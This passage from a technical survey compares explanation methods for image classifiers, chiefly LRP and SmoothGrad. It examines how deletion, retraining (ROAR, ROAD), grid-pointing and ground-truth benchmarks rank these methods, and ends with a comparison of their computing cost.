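| White fill, most relevant first | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Black fill, least relevant first | 3, 2, 2, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | B |

The three tests use the same maps and classifier, but they don't all favor the same map. With a black fill, map A does better because it deletes both ears early. A white fill can't hide white ears, so only deleting the nose matters, and map B does that sooner. When the least relevant pixels are deleted first, a smaller fall in the score is better. Map B does better here too, because it starts with the ear that the detector doesn't need.

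The fill value matters even in a linear classifier. Replacing pixel i with the value c lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − c), which is the pixel's contribution against a baseline of c. With a black fill (c = 0), gradient times input, or equivalently LRP-0, therefore gives the best possible ranking. For the earlier classifier S = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and the image (0.1, 0.8), SmoothGrad does worse on this test because it ranks the pixels by sensitivity rather than by the contribution that the test measures.

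For a linear classifier, removing the highest-ranked pixels first or last produces the same ranking of maps. With n pixels, the one at rank p is missing from n + 1 − p of the altered images in one direction and from p in the other. The total falls in the score from the two tests therefore add up to the same constant for every map, so a map that does better in one test also does better in the other. If the two orders disagree about a real network, the cause must be pixels that affect each other's importance, such as those in the two ears.

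### Early results without retraining

Samek and colleagues ran the deletion test on 5,040 images each from ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, two collections of scenes. One CNN classified the ImageNet images, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified the scenes. The researchers replaced 100 blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, with random values. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

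Samek and colleagues tested LRP with the epsilon rule (ε = 0.01 and ε = 100) and with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). They compared it with gradient maps and with deconvolution, an older method that discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came next and gradient maps came last. On SUN397, gradient maps did worse than deleting blocks in random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradients were unreliable there because the network was trained on a different collection.

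This is good evidence that these versions of LRP find influential regions better than a plain gradient map does. But the gradient maps in the experiment ignored signs, so a block could rank high because changing it would raise the score. The test may also favour LRP, because both are meant to measure contribution. Samek and colleagues argue that it doesn't, since the test doesn't depend on conservation. They are right about conservation, but they also concede that gradient maps address a slightly different problem. SmoothGrad appeared two years later, so the experiment can't show whether averaging the gradients would have closed the gap.

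Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, tested SmoothGrad but not LRP. They divided each photograph into irregular segments that followed its content, and deleted whole segments instead of square blocks. On all five ImageNet networks they tested, SmoothGrad scored 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than the plain gradient and also beat Integrated Gradients. The best single method was Grad-CAM on Inception, ResNet-101 and VGG-19, Guided Backpropagation on ResNet-50, and SmoothGrad on Xception. A method's success on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

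### Retraining on the damaged images

The class score may also fall just because the damaged image is unlike the training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there, and the original network had not been trained to use it.

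Their alternative, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks on the damaged images:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

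The first test of retraining after deletion used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The test used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed the same until the useful features began to be deleted, as it should.

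They then applied ROAR to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (food photographs) and Birdsnap (bird photographs). The SmoothGrad versions averaged the explanations for 15 noisy copies of each image. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks. Without any deletions, accuracy was 84.5% on Food-101 and 66.7% on Birdsnap.

| Pixels deleted according to | Food-101, 50% deleted | Food-101, 90% deleted | Birdsnap, 50% deleted | Birdsnap, 90% deleted |
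|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75.8% | 68.4% | 51.1% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 78.9% | 69.6% | 56.3% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 83.1% | 78.4% | 58.3% | 56.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0% | 83.1% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 64.8% | 8.3% | 33.0% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 67.4% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 9.2% |

Plain SmoothGrad did worse than both the gradient and a random choice of pixels. Deleting the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than every other method in the table. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, and they warn against treating the methods they tested as representative of others.

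Part of plain SmoothGrad's failure comes from the signs of its scores. When pixels are ranked from the most positive derivative to the most negative, deleting the top 90% leaves those with the most negative derivatives, which may affect the class score just as strongly. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single gradient, which ranks pixels in the same order as its absolute value, was enough to make it slightly better than a random choice. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends absolute values for photographs, so plain SmoothGrad's failure concerns signed maps that its developers would not normally display.

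Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, where they kept the highest-ranked pixels and deleted the rest, so higher accuracy was better. On Food-101, a network retrained on the 10% of pixels with the highest SmoothGrad values reached 83.3%, against 73.1% for squared SmoothGrad and 68.1% for a random choice. Plain SmoothGrad therefore had the best result in this experiment, although it had one of the worst when the top pixels were deleted. A network retrained on the 10% with the lowest values did almost as well, at 83.1%, so pixels at both ends of the ranking evidently provided useful information that a random selection didn't.

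### What the new network learns

ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network, so it no longer tests the one that the map was supposed to explain. Suppose a hospital's classifier diagnoses patients from the label in the corner of the X-ray, and a faithful map highlights the label. ROAR deletes the label from every X-ray and trains a new network on the edited images. If the new network learns to diagnose just as accurately from the lungs, the faithful map gets a poor result.

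Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated information can hide a pixel's importance. They recommend deleting increasing shares of the image and noting when accuracy drops sharply. But in the hospital's case, that drop would come only when the deletions reached the lungs, which the original classifier ignored.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a counterexample with two pixels. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label is always the value of pixel 1. Suppose a poorly trained network looks only at pixel 2, and its map correctly highlights that pixel. A network retrained without pixel 2 has perfect accuracy, so the map gets the worst possible result. A fixed map that always highlights pixel 1 gets the best possible result, because deleting pixel 1 reduces accuracy to chance, even though this map contains no information about the network.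 ROAR favours the map that highlights the pixel needed for the task, but a person checking this network needs to know that it uses pixel 2.

The holes can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the pixels that a good map highlights leaves holes on the side with the object. The retrained network can tell the side from the position of the holes, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

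They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the set of deleted positions, x′ the altered image, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The term I(C; x′ | M) is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The term I(C; M) is the information about the class in the shape of the holes. The last term corrects for this when the network can't easily tell which pixels are missing, but it is zero if the network can tell exactly, as it nearly always can with a fixed fill colour.

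Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training networks on CIFAR-10 using only the positions of the deleted pixels. When those positions came from Integrated Gradients maps averaged over noisy copies of each image, as in SmoothGrad, the networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The leak could also help explain why both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking worked so well on Food-101, though nobody has shown that it did.

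### Filling the holes less visibly

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all their values together. It also adds a little noise to keep a network from recognising the pattern. ROAD doesn't retrain the classifier, so evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

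To see how much the fill value matters, they ranked eight methods under different versions of the test. The eight were Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and three averaged versions of each: plain SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. They did not test LRP. The table shows the rank correlation between pairs of rankings on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

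| Rankings compared | Fixed fill colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour, a method's rank in one version of the test barely predicted its rank in another. Rong and colleagues report that a comparison by Tomsett and colleagues (2020) also found alarmingly little agreement among tests without retraining. Filling in the deleted pixels from neighbouring ones made the rankings much more similar.

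The change of fill also changed how SmoothGrad ranked. Before the change, the plain SmoothGrad average was the worst of the four methods based on Integrated Gradients when the most relevant pixels were deleted first, and the best when the least relevant were. With the less visible fill, it was the best in both orders, and the squared and variance versions came last. The squared version still did well with Guided Backpropagation. The much better ROAR results for squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad therefore don't hold in general. They didn't hold even with retraining and a fixed fill on CIFAR-10, where ordinary Integrated Gradients beat all three averaged versions when the most relevant pixels were deleted first.

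These results also show that a deletion score depends on both which pixels are removed and in what order, which the map determines, and what replaces them, which the experimenter chooses. If changing only the replacement changes how the methods rank, the original ranking depended partly on the replacement used.

### Blurry maps and large holes

Tests that give consistent results can still share a bias. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the less successful methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Song and colleagues tested whether the shape of the deleted areas could explain the results. They retrained ResNet-50 on bird photographs from the CUB-200 collection after deleting either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area.

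| Accuracy after deleting | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random single pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither choice depends on the network, but ROAR rates the rectangle highly as an explanation because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels on CIFAR-10. A network can estimate an isolated missing pixel from those around it, but not the middle of a large hole.

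Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the image, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about what the network relies on. Yet the Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the other filter did so in 74. ROAD had the same bias, with the two filters improving results in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons, respectively. The maps included gradients, SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, but not LRP.

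An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a method whose maps did slightly worse than Grad-CAM's under ROAR on CIFAR-10. After smoothing, they performed similarly to Grad-CAM's.

The bias makes it hard to compare LRP with SmoothGrad. LRP composites can produce much smoother maps than a gradient, and these maps may score better on a deletion test because of the shape of their highlights. Averaging over a larger number of noisy copies could raise SmoothGrad's score for the same reason. A fair comparison would first bring both maps to the same coarseness. Samek and colleagues partly did this by deleting blocks of 9 by 9 pixels for every method, although a map's top-ranked blocks can still be next to each other or far apart.

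Someone checking a single map can control for shape more easily. If the map highlights the label on an X-ray, they can cover the label, then cover patches of the same size and shape elsewhere, trying several fill colours each time. If the diagnosis changes only when the label is covered, whatever the colour, the shape of the covered area is unlikely to be the reason.

### Predicting the size of the change

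Deletion tests use only the order of the pixels, while infidelity and faithfulness correlation also use their attribution scores. Infidelity, introduced by Yeh and colleagues, measures how badly a map predicts changes in the class score. To compute faithfulness correlation, researchers hide many random sets of pixels and calculate the correlation between the sum of each set's attribution scores and the resulting fall in the class score. Sensitivity-n, a similar measure by Ancona and colleagues, calculates this correlation separately for sets of different sizes.

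Infidelity and faithfulness correlation suit different kinds of map. In the linear classifier with the image (0.1, 0.8), blackening pixel 1 lowers its value by 0.1 and the score by 0.3. The formula for infidelity multiplies the map's value by the change in the pixel. For the gradient, this gives the correct drop in score, 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, but for LRP-0 it gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, because relevance already includes the pixel's value. Faithfulness correlation compares the map's value directly with the drop in score. LRP-0's values of 0.3 and 0.8 equal the drops for the two pixels, while the gradient's values of 3 and 1 put the pixels in the wrong order. Researchers can convert one kind of map into the other before they apply a measure, so a published score is hard to interpret unless they say whether they did.

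*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* applies both measures to ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Soft pullback" is the paper's softened version of the gradient.

| | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.8 | 0.24 |
| DeepLIFT | 73.2 | 0.20 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.39 |

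SmoothGrad does better than the plain gradient on both measures. It ties with Integrated Gradients on infidelity and does better on correlation, even though Integrated Gradients measures contribution, which might have given it an advantage. Results vary widely between photographs. SmoothGrad's correlation averages 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so for many images the map predicts the effect of hiding pixels poorly or not at all.

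Soft pullback's infidelity is less than a tenth of the gradient's, but its lead on correlation is much smaller. Multiplying every value in a map by ten changes its infidelity but not its correlation, so some of the infidelity gap may come from the scale of the maps. The comparison did not include LRP.

### Recent tests

Few deletion tests compare LRP with SmoothGrad. Valle and colleagues' test included both, but it altered the pixels instead of deleting them. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary deletion test on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. They compared SmoothGrad with two variants of LRP for transformers: AttnLRP, which has special rules for the attention layers, and Chefer-LRP, which scores patches of the image instead of single pixels. They deleted the least relevant pixels first and plotted the probability of the class.

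Wróbel and colleagues' own method, DAVE, kept the probability high for the longest on both networks. It removes the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the attention weights and other internal settings, then averages the result over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. The researchers discuss the deletion curves only to show DAVE's advantage and don't rank the older methods against each other. The maps also differ greatly in coarseness, since Wróbel and colleagues had to enlarge Chefer-LRP's patch scores to the size of the image. Even a clear gap between the curves would therefore be hard to attribute to faithfulness alone.

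In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) report results for SmoothGrad on six networks, but not for LRP. They used 50 copies of each image with 10% noise. Besides deletion, they ran an insertion test, which reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the network's confidence rises. Better explanations score lower on deletion and higher on insertion.

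| | Deletion, SmoothGrad | Deletion, Integrated Gradients | Insertion, SmoothGrad | Insertion, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.514 | 0.388 | 0.183 | 0.395 |
| EfficientNet | 0.544 | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.359 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.560 | 0.467 | 0.077 | 0.169 |
| ViT-Base | 0.798 | 0.649 | 0.367 | 0.535 |
| EVA-02 | 0.828 | 0.726 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| DeiT3 | 0.778 | 0.679 | 0.429 | 0.644 |

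SmoothGrad did worse than Integrated Gradients on every network in both tests, and it had the lowest insertion score of all six methods each time. In 2019, Rieger and Hansen had found that SmoothGrad did better than Integrated Gradients, including on ResNet-101, where SmoothGrad scored 77.7 and Integrated Gradients 76.0.

Rieger and Hansen summed each map over whole segments, which cancels much of the speckle, and deleted those segments, while Myana and colleagues deleted individual pixels in order of rank. Myana and colleagues also gave Integrated Gradients a black baseline, which would help that method if the deleted pixels also turned black. Neither experiment can show which of these differences mattered. That would require running both methods on the same network and varying the size of the deleted regions and the fill value separately.

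## Whether the map finds evidence whose location is known

Deletion tests damage an image to find out where the evidence was. Researchers can avoid the damage by building a test in which they already know where the evidence is, then measuring how much of the attribution map falls there. The result is only as reliable as their knowledge of that location, which is most certain when they control the network's connections and least certain when they only assume that the network relies on the object.

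### Cells that cannot affect the score

One common test, the Grid Pointing Game, joins four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, and the attribution method explains the score for one class at a time. The grid score is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls in that class's cell, so a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 25%. But the network can use the whole grid. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other, and a faithful map would highlight both cells.

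Rao, Böhle and Schiele remove this doubt in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. In their strictest design, DiFull, the convolutional layers process each of the four photographs in the grid separately, and each cell has its own copy of the layers that compute the class scores. That copy gives zero weight to the other three cells, so they cannot affect its score and any attribution there is an error. Two of the four photographs show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight everything typical of a class. Grad-CAM fails because it highlights both, although only one can affect the score.

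Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method for VGG-19, ResNet-152 and several other CNNs trained on ImageNet. Their main version of LRP combined the epsilon rule (ε = 0.25) in the fully connected layers, the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers and the box rule at the pixels. In DiFull, this version of LRP, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all put nearly all their attribution in the right cell. This result is fairly easy to achieve, because a zero weight passes down neither gradient nor relevance. DiFull also doesn't test whether the scores inside the right cell are correct.

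Plain SmoothGrad wasn't tested in DiFull, but its result follows from its definition. The class score doesn't depend on the disconnected pixels, so their gradient is zero in every noisy copy, and so is the average. This is true for any network that computes the same function.

LRP has no such guarantee. Rao and colleagues added a layer with two extra neurons that collect the activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Suppose the right cell contributes 1 to a neuron in the next layer, and the two extra neurons contribute 9 and −9. The total is still 1, so the network's output doesn't change. But z-plus leaves out the −9 and divides the relevance in the ratio 1 to 9, so 90% of it goes to cells that can't affect the score. In their example on VGG-19, nearly all the relevance moved to the disconnected cells. LRP-0 would avoid this error because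 the relevance passed down through the two extra neurons cancels.

These two neurons don't come from a trained network, so we can't use the example to estimate how often z-plus makes this mistake in practice. But it shows that a bright region in a z-plus map can be completely irrelevant to the score.

### Why LRP led the grid test

In the ordinary grid, where all four cells can affect the score, the LRP composite clearly outperformed the other methods when attribution was measured at the input pixels. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were almost as likely to put positive attribution in the wrong cells as in the right one.

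LRP's lead depended on the propagation rule. Rao and colleagues replaced z-plus in the convolutional layers with the gamma rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight set by γ. The maps located the right cell poorly when γ was 0.01 or less, and well when it was 0.1 or more.

This is partly because the grid score counts only positive attribution. Suppose a map has two pixels in the right cell, with scores of 6 and −4, and two in a wrong cell, with scores of 5 and −5. The wrong cell's scores sum to zero, but the grid score is only 6/(6 + 5), or 55%. If we average the scores within each cell, the right cell gets 1 and the wrong cell gets 0, so the grid score rises to 100%.

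Speckle of mixed signs therefore lowers the grid score even when the positive and negative values cancel out over the cell. A rule that suppresses negative contributions avoids this by carrying the signs from the last convolutional layer down to the pixels almost unchanged. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also located the right cell well at that layer. Rao and colleagues conclude that the successful versions of LRP leave part of the network's computation out of the map, because they neglect negative contributions between that layer and the pixels.

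### Averaging, blurring and batch normalization

Rao and colleagues never compared LRP directly with SmoothGrad. They compared SmoothGrad's averaging with blurring a finished map, using VGG-11 and ResNet-18. For the averaging, they used 15 noisy copies and whichever noise level between 1% and 30% worked best. Blurring gave the better grid score except for gradient times input on ResNet-18.

Blurring does well here because it cancels opposite signs in neighbouring pixels, as the example with 6, −4, 5 and −5 shows. The test also favours very coarse maps. The blur covered 129 pixels in each direction, more than half the width of a cell, so it would have erased any detail within the photograph. In DiFull, blurring lowered the scores somewhat because it spread attribution across the borders between cells.

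Rao and colleagues attribute the exception to batch normalization, a step in many CNNs that subtracts a channel's average value and rescales the result. Suppose a channel averages 6, a neuron in it outputs 5, and the next weight is 2. Without normalization, the neuron contributes 10. After subtracting the average (and ignoring the rescaling), it contributes −2, and a bias adds the missing 12. The network can compute the same total either way, but the neuron's contribution changes sign, and blurring works only if the signs are informative.

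To test this, they added batch normalization to VGG-19, which normally has none. Blurring had greatly improved gradient times input on the ordinary VGG-19, but it did not systematically improve it on the new version. Batch normalization probably prevents the improvement, though the experiment doesn't establish that the signs are the reason. The result also matters for LRP-0, which equals gradient times input in these networks.

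### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, controlled the images without altering the network. They used computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. Only the sphere contains the information needed to answer this question, so a good map should highlight it.

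Two measures show how well a map locates the target object. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on the target. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's highest-scoring pixels that lie on the target, counting only as many pixels as the target contains. A map that scored every pixel equally would have an average mass accuracy of about 3%, because the average target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels.

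The table covers the simple questions that the network answered correctly, each with a single target. The last column counts attribution on any object, not just the target.

| | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus with the box rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients, grey baseline | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
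| SmoothGrad (squared for mass) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient (squared for mass) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input (squared gradient) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

LRP led on both measures for the target, and also on harder questions involving several objects. This is the most direct evidence that LRP locates the relevant object better than SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's advantage over the plain gradient depended on the size of the target. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, SmoothGrad had a mass accuracy of 0.80, slightly below the gradient's 0.82, while LRP had 0.91.

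These are each method's best results, since Arras and colleagues tried many settings on the test questions themselves and reported the most successful, without confirming the choice on a separate set of questions. SmoothGrad did best with 300 copies and 5% noise. With at most 100 copies and at least 10% noise, closer to what its developers recommend, it lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and was hardly better than the gradient. LRP also depended on its settings, and performed very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer. Samek also helped to develop LRP, and in BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from a Berlin research institute, he says he was "extremely happy" with its result. The tuning gave every method the same opportunity, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

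The way the colour channels are combined also raises the scores. Each pixel has three attribution scores, for red, green and blue, and Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them. Adding up the squares usually gave the best mass accuracy. Suppose a target pixel has a score of 3 in one channel and three background pixels have a score of 1 each. The target's share is 3/6, or 50%, but after squaring it is 9/12, or 75%. Squaring raises the mass accuracy of any map whose highest scores are in the right place, and makes it harder to see how much the map spreads over the rest of the image. Rank accuracy is safer, because squaring doesn't change the order of scores that have the same sign.

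Integrated Gradients benefited from the grey background. Its mass accuracy was 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with the average colour of the images as the baseline. That average colour nearly matches the background, so multiplying by the difference between image and baseline makes the background almost blank whatever the network does. LRP with the box rule doesn't have this advantage.

SmoothGrad doesn't get it either, and puts about a quarter of its attribution on the empty surface. This isn't necessarily a mistake for a sensitivity map, because brightening a patch of grey beside the sphere might change the answer even though the patch supplied none of the evidence for it. LRP's map would still be more useful to someone who wants to know where the evidence was.

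The network might also use evidence outside the target. Shadows, for example, can reveal an object's shape, but the test counts them as background. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 and SmoothGrad's was 0.55, so shadows don't explain the gap. In one wrong answer, the network called a yellow ball brown. Mass accuracy on the ball was zero for every method, and the maps highlighted a brown cylinder nearby. This single case suggests that the maps can reflect the network's mistakes, so a map that misses the target is a failure only if the network used the target.

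### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measure what the network uses by removing parts of the object. They generated 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. They can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no hole in the image, and the training set included birds with missing parts. The altered images therefore resemble the network's training data, unlike those in an ordinary deletion test.

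To score a map, they add up the attribution on each part, rank the parts by that total, and compare the ranking with how much the class score falls when each part is missing. They also check whether the map for another species highlights the parts that the bird shares with that species. The overall score also includes checks on whether the map includes all the important parts and leaves out the unimportant ones.

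Chefer-LRP on a vision transformer had the second-highest overall score among 24 combinations of network and method. It was the only tested method called LRP, but it has rules for attention layers, so its score is a poor guide to how LRP performs on a CNN. Gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP-0, worked better on the two CNNs than on the transformer. Hesse and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks, so a method that ranks high on one network may not rank high on another.

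All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the maps may be wrong, or that one number per part may be too simple to describe the network. The test also treats a beak and a tail as unimportant if either alone is enough to identify the species, like the two ears in the saturation example. A map that highlights both would lose points for showing evidence that the network uses.

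### Shapes on textured backgrounds

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) included both LRP and SmoothGrad in their tests for *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*. They drew simple shapes on a textured background and calculated each image's label from the shapes with a known formula. The formula also gives each shape's importance, which they used as the correct map. They made three collections of images, with a background of regular lines, a single wood texture, or one of 5,640 textures, and trained a CNN on each collection until its predictions were nearly perfect.

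The table compares each map with the correct map in two ways. Distance is the effort needed to turn one map into the other by moving attribution across the image, so lower is better. Overlap is 1 if the two maps are identical.

| | Lines, distance | Lines, overlap | Wood, distance | Wood, overlap | Many textures, distance | Many textures, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
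| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.027 | 0.322 | 0.020 | 0.249 | 0.025 |

LRP ranked first or second among the 13 methods on every measure, but its overlap was only 9–20%, so its maps were far from correct. SmoothGrad did much worse than the gradient it averages. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think this is because the noisy copies were too different from the training images. That explanation is plausible for the first two collections, where the background never varied, but SmoothGrad did almost as badly when the network had been trained on thousands of textures.

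The settings may matter more. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran every method with the default settings of public software, and they don't report SmoothGrad's noise level, its number of copies, or LRP's propagation rules. Too much noise or too few copies could produce this result on any background. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using SmoothGrad with default settings, but weak evidence against using it with well-chosen ones.

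Using the whole shape as the correct map also assumes that the network gives every pixel of the shape the same importance. A network that predicts the labels almost perfectly must get the information from the shapes, but it might recognise a square by its corners. A faithful map would then highlight only the corners and overlap poorly with a map of the whole square.

### Why an object's outline is weaker evidence

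The background of an ordinary photograph may contain evidence that the classifier uses, as the grass did for the dog classifier. If maps are scored against the animal's outline, a map that only traces the animal would score higher than a faithful one. Arras and colleagues cite a classifier that reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape, where there was no outline to compare with the map.

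Overlap can also be high for reasons unrelated to the network. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, so a method that always points to the centre does well in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Measures that compare the highlighted area with the whole outline penalise a map for highlighting only the head, even when the network used only the head. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that composites put a higher share of relevance inside object boxes. This evidence is weaker because it relies on overlap, although their test of hiding the object or its surroundings strengthened it somewhat.

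### Where the results conflict

Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that a composite separated a cat from a dog where z-plus in every layer failed. In the rendered scenes, z-plus with the box rule did as well as the composites or better. The difference comes from the task. A classifier processes a photograph in the same way whichever class someone asks about, so only the backward pass can separate the cat from the dog. In the rendered scenes, the network receives the question along with the image, and the question changes which neurons are active, so the strongest activations can lead z-plus to the right object.

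Arras and colleagues take LRP's good results as a sign that the convergence described by Sixt and colleagues may do little harm in a 12-layer network. But they explained only the network's own answer. To test this, they would have had to compare the maps for "red" and "blue" on the same question. If both maps highlighted the ball, both would score perfectly on location, but neither would explain why the network chose red.

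Studies also disagree about whether to discard the sign of a map's values. Squaring the gradient improved its results when Hooker and colleagues deleted pixels and retrained the network, but taking absolute values of Integrated Gradients slightly lowered the overall score on the synthetic birds. The absolute values helped to find all the important parts but made it harder to tell which species a part supported. A part that counts strongly against a species affects that species' score, so it belongs in a map of everything the network used, but including it in a map of the evidence for that species is an error unless the map keeps the minus sign.

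## Computing cost and the networks each method can handle

LRP located the known evidence better than SmoothGrad in both artificial-image tests that included them. But a hospital can use LRP only if someone has worked out propagation rules for every type of layer in its classifier. SmoothGrad needs no new rules, because it uses gradients the software already computes, but it needs many more passes through the network.

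### Counting the passes

An LRP map takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass. A SmoothGrad map takes an ordinary forward and backward pass for each of its n noisy copies. The table shows the number of passes for 1,000 images, with n = 50.

| | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, one class | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SmoothGrad, one class | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| LRP, two classes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
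| SmoothGrad, two classes | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The last two rows apply when a user computes a second map for another class to check whether the map changes with the class. The maps for both classes can use the same forward pass. Averaging an LRP map over 50 noisy copies takes about as much computation as SmoothGrad.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic operations needed to produce one map on the vision transformer ViT-Base. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for such networks, took 67 billion. The paper does not test SmoothGrad, but an ordinary gradient, like AttnLRP, needs one forward and one backward pass. If both take about the same number of operations, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of the image would take roughly 3,400 billion. RISE, which hides random parts of the image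 thousands of times, took 141,000 billion.

Users can choose the number of copies. By default, Captum, a library of attribution methods, uses 5, while Xplique, a similar library, uses 50. Using 5 copies instead of 50 takes a tenth of the computation but makes the sampling error about three times as large. For the ReLU neuron with a smoothed gradient of 0.69, the standard error rises from 0.065 to 0.21. SmoothDiff would avoid this trade-off, since Hill and colleagues designed it to approximate the average without sampling.

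### Batching, memory and measured times

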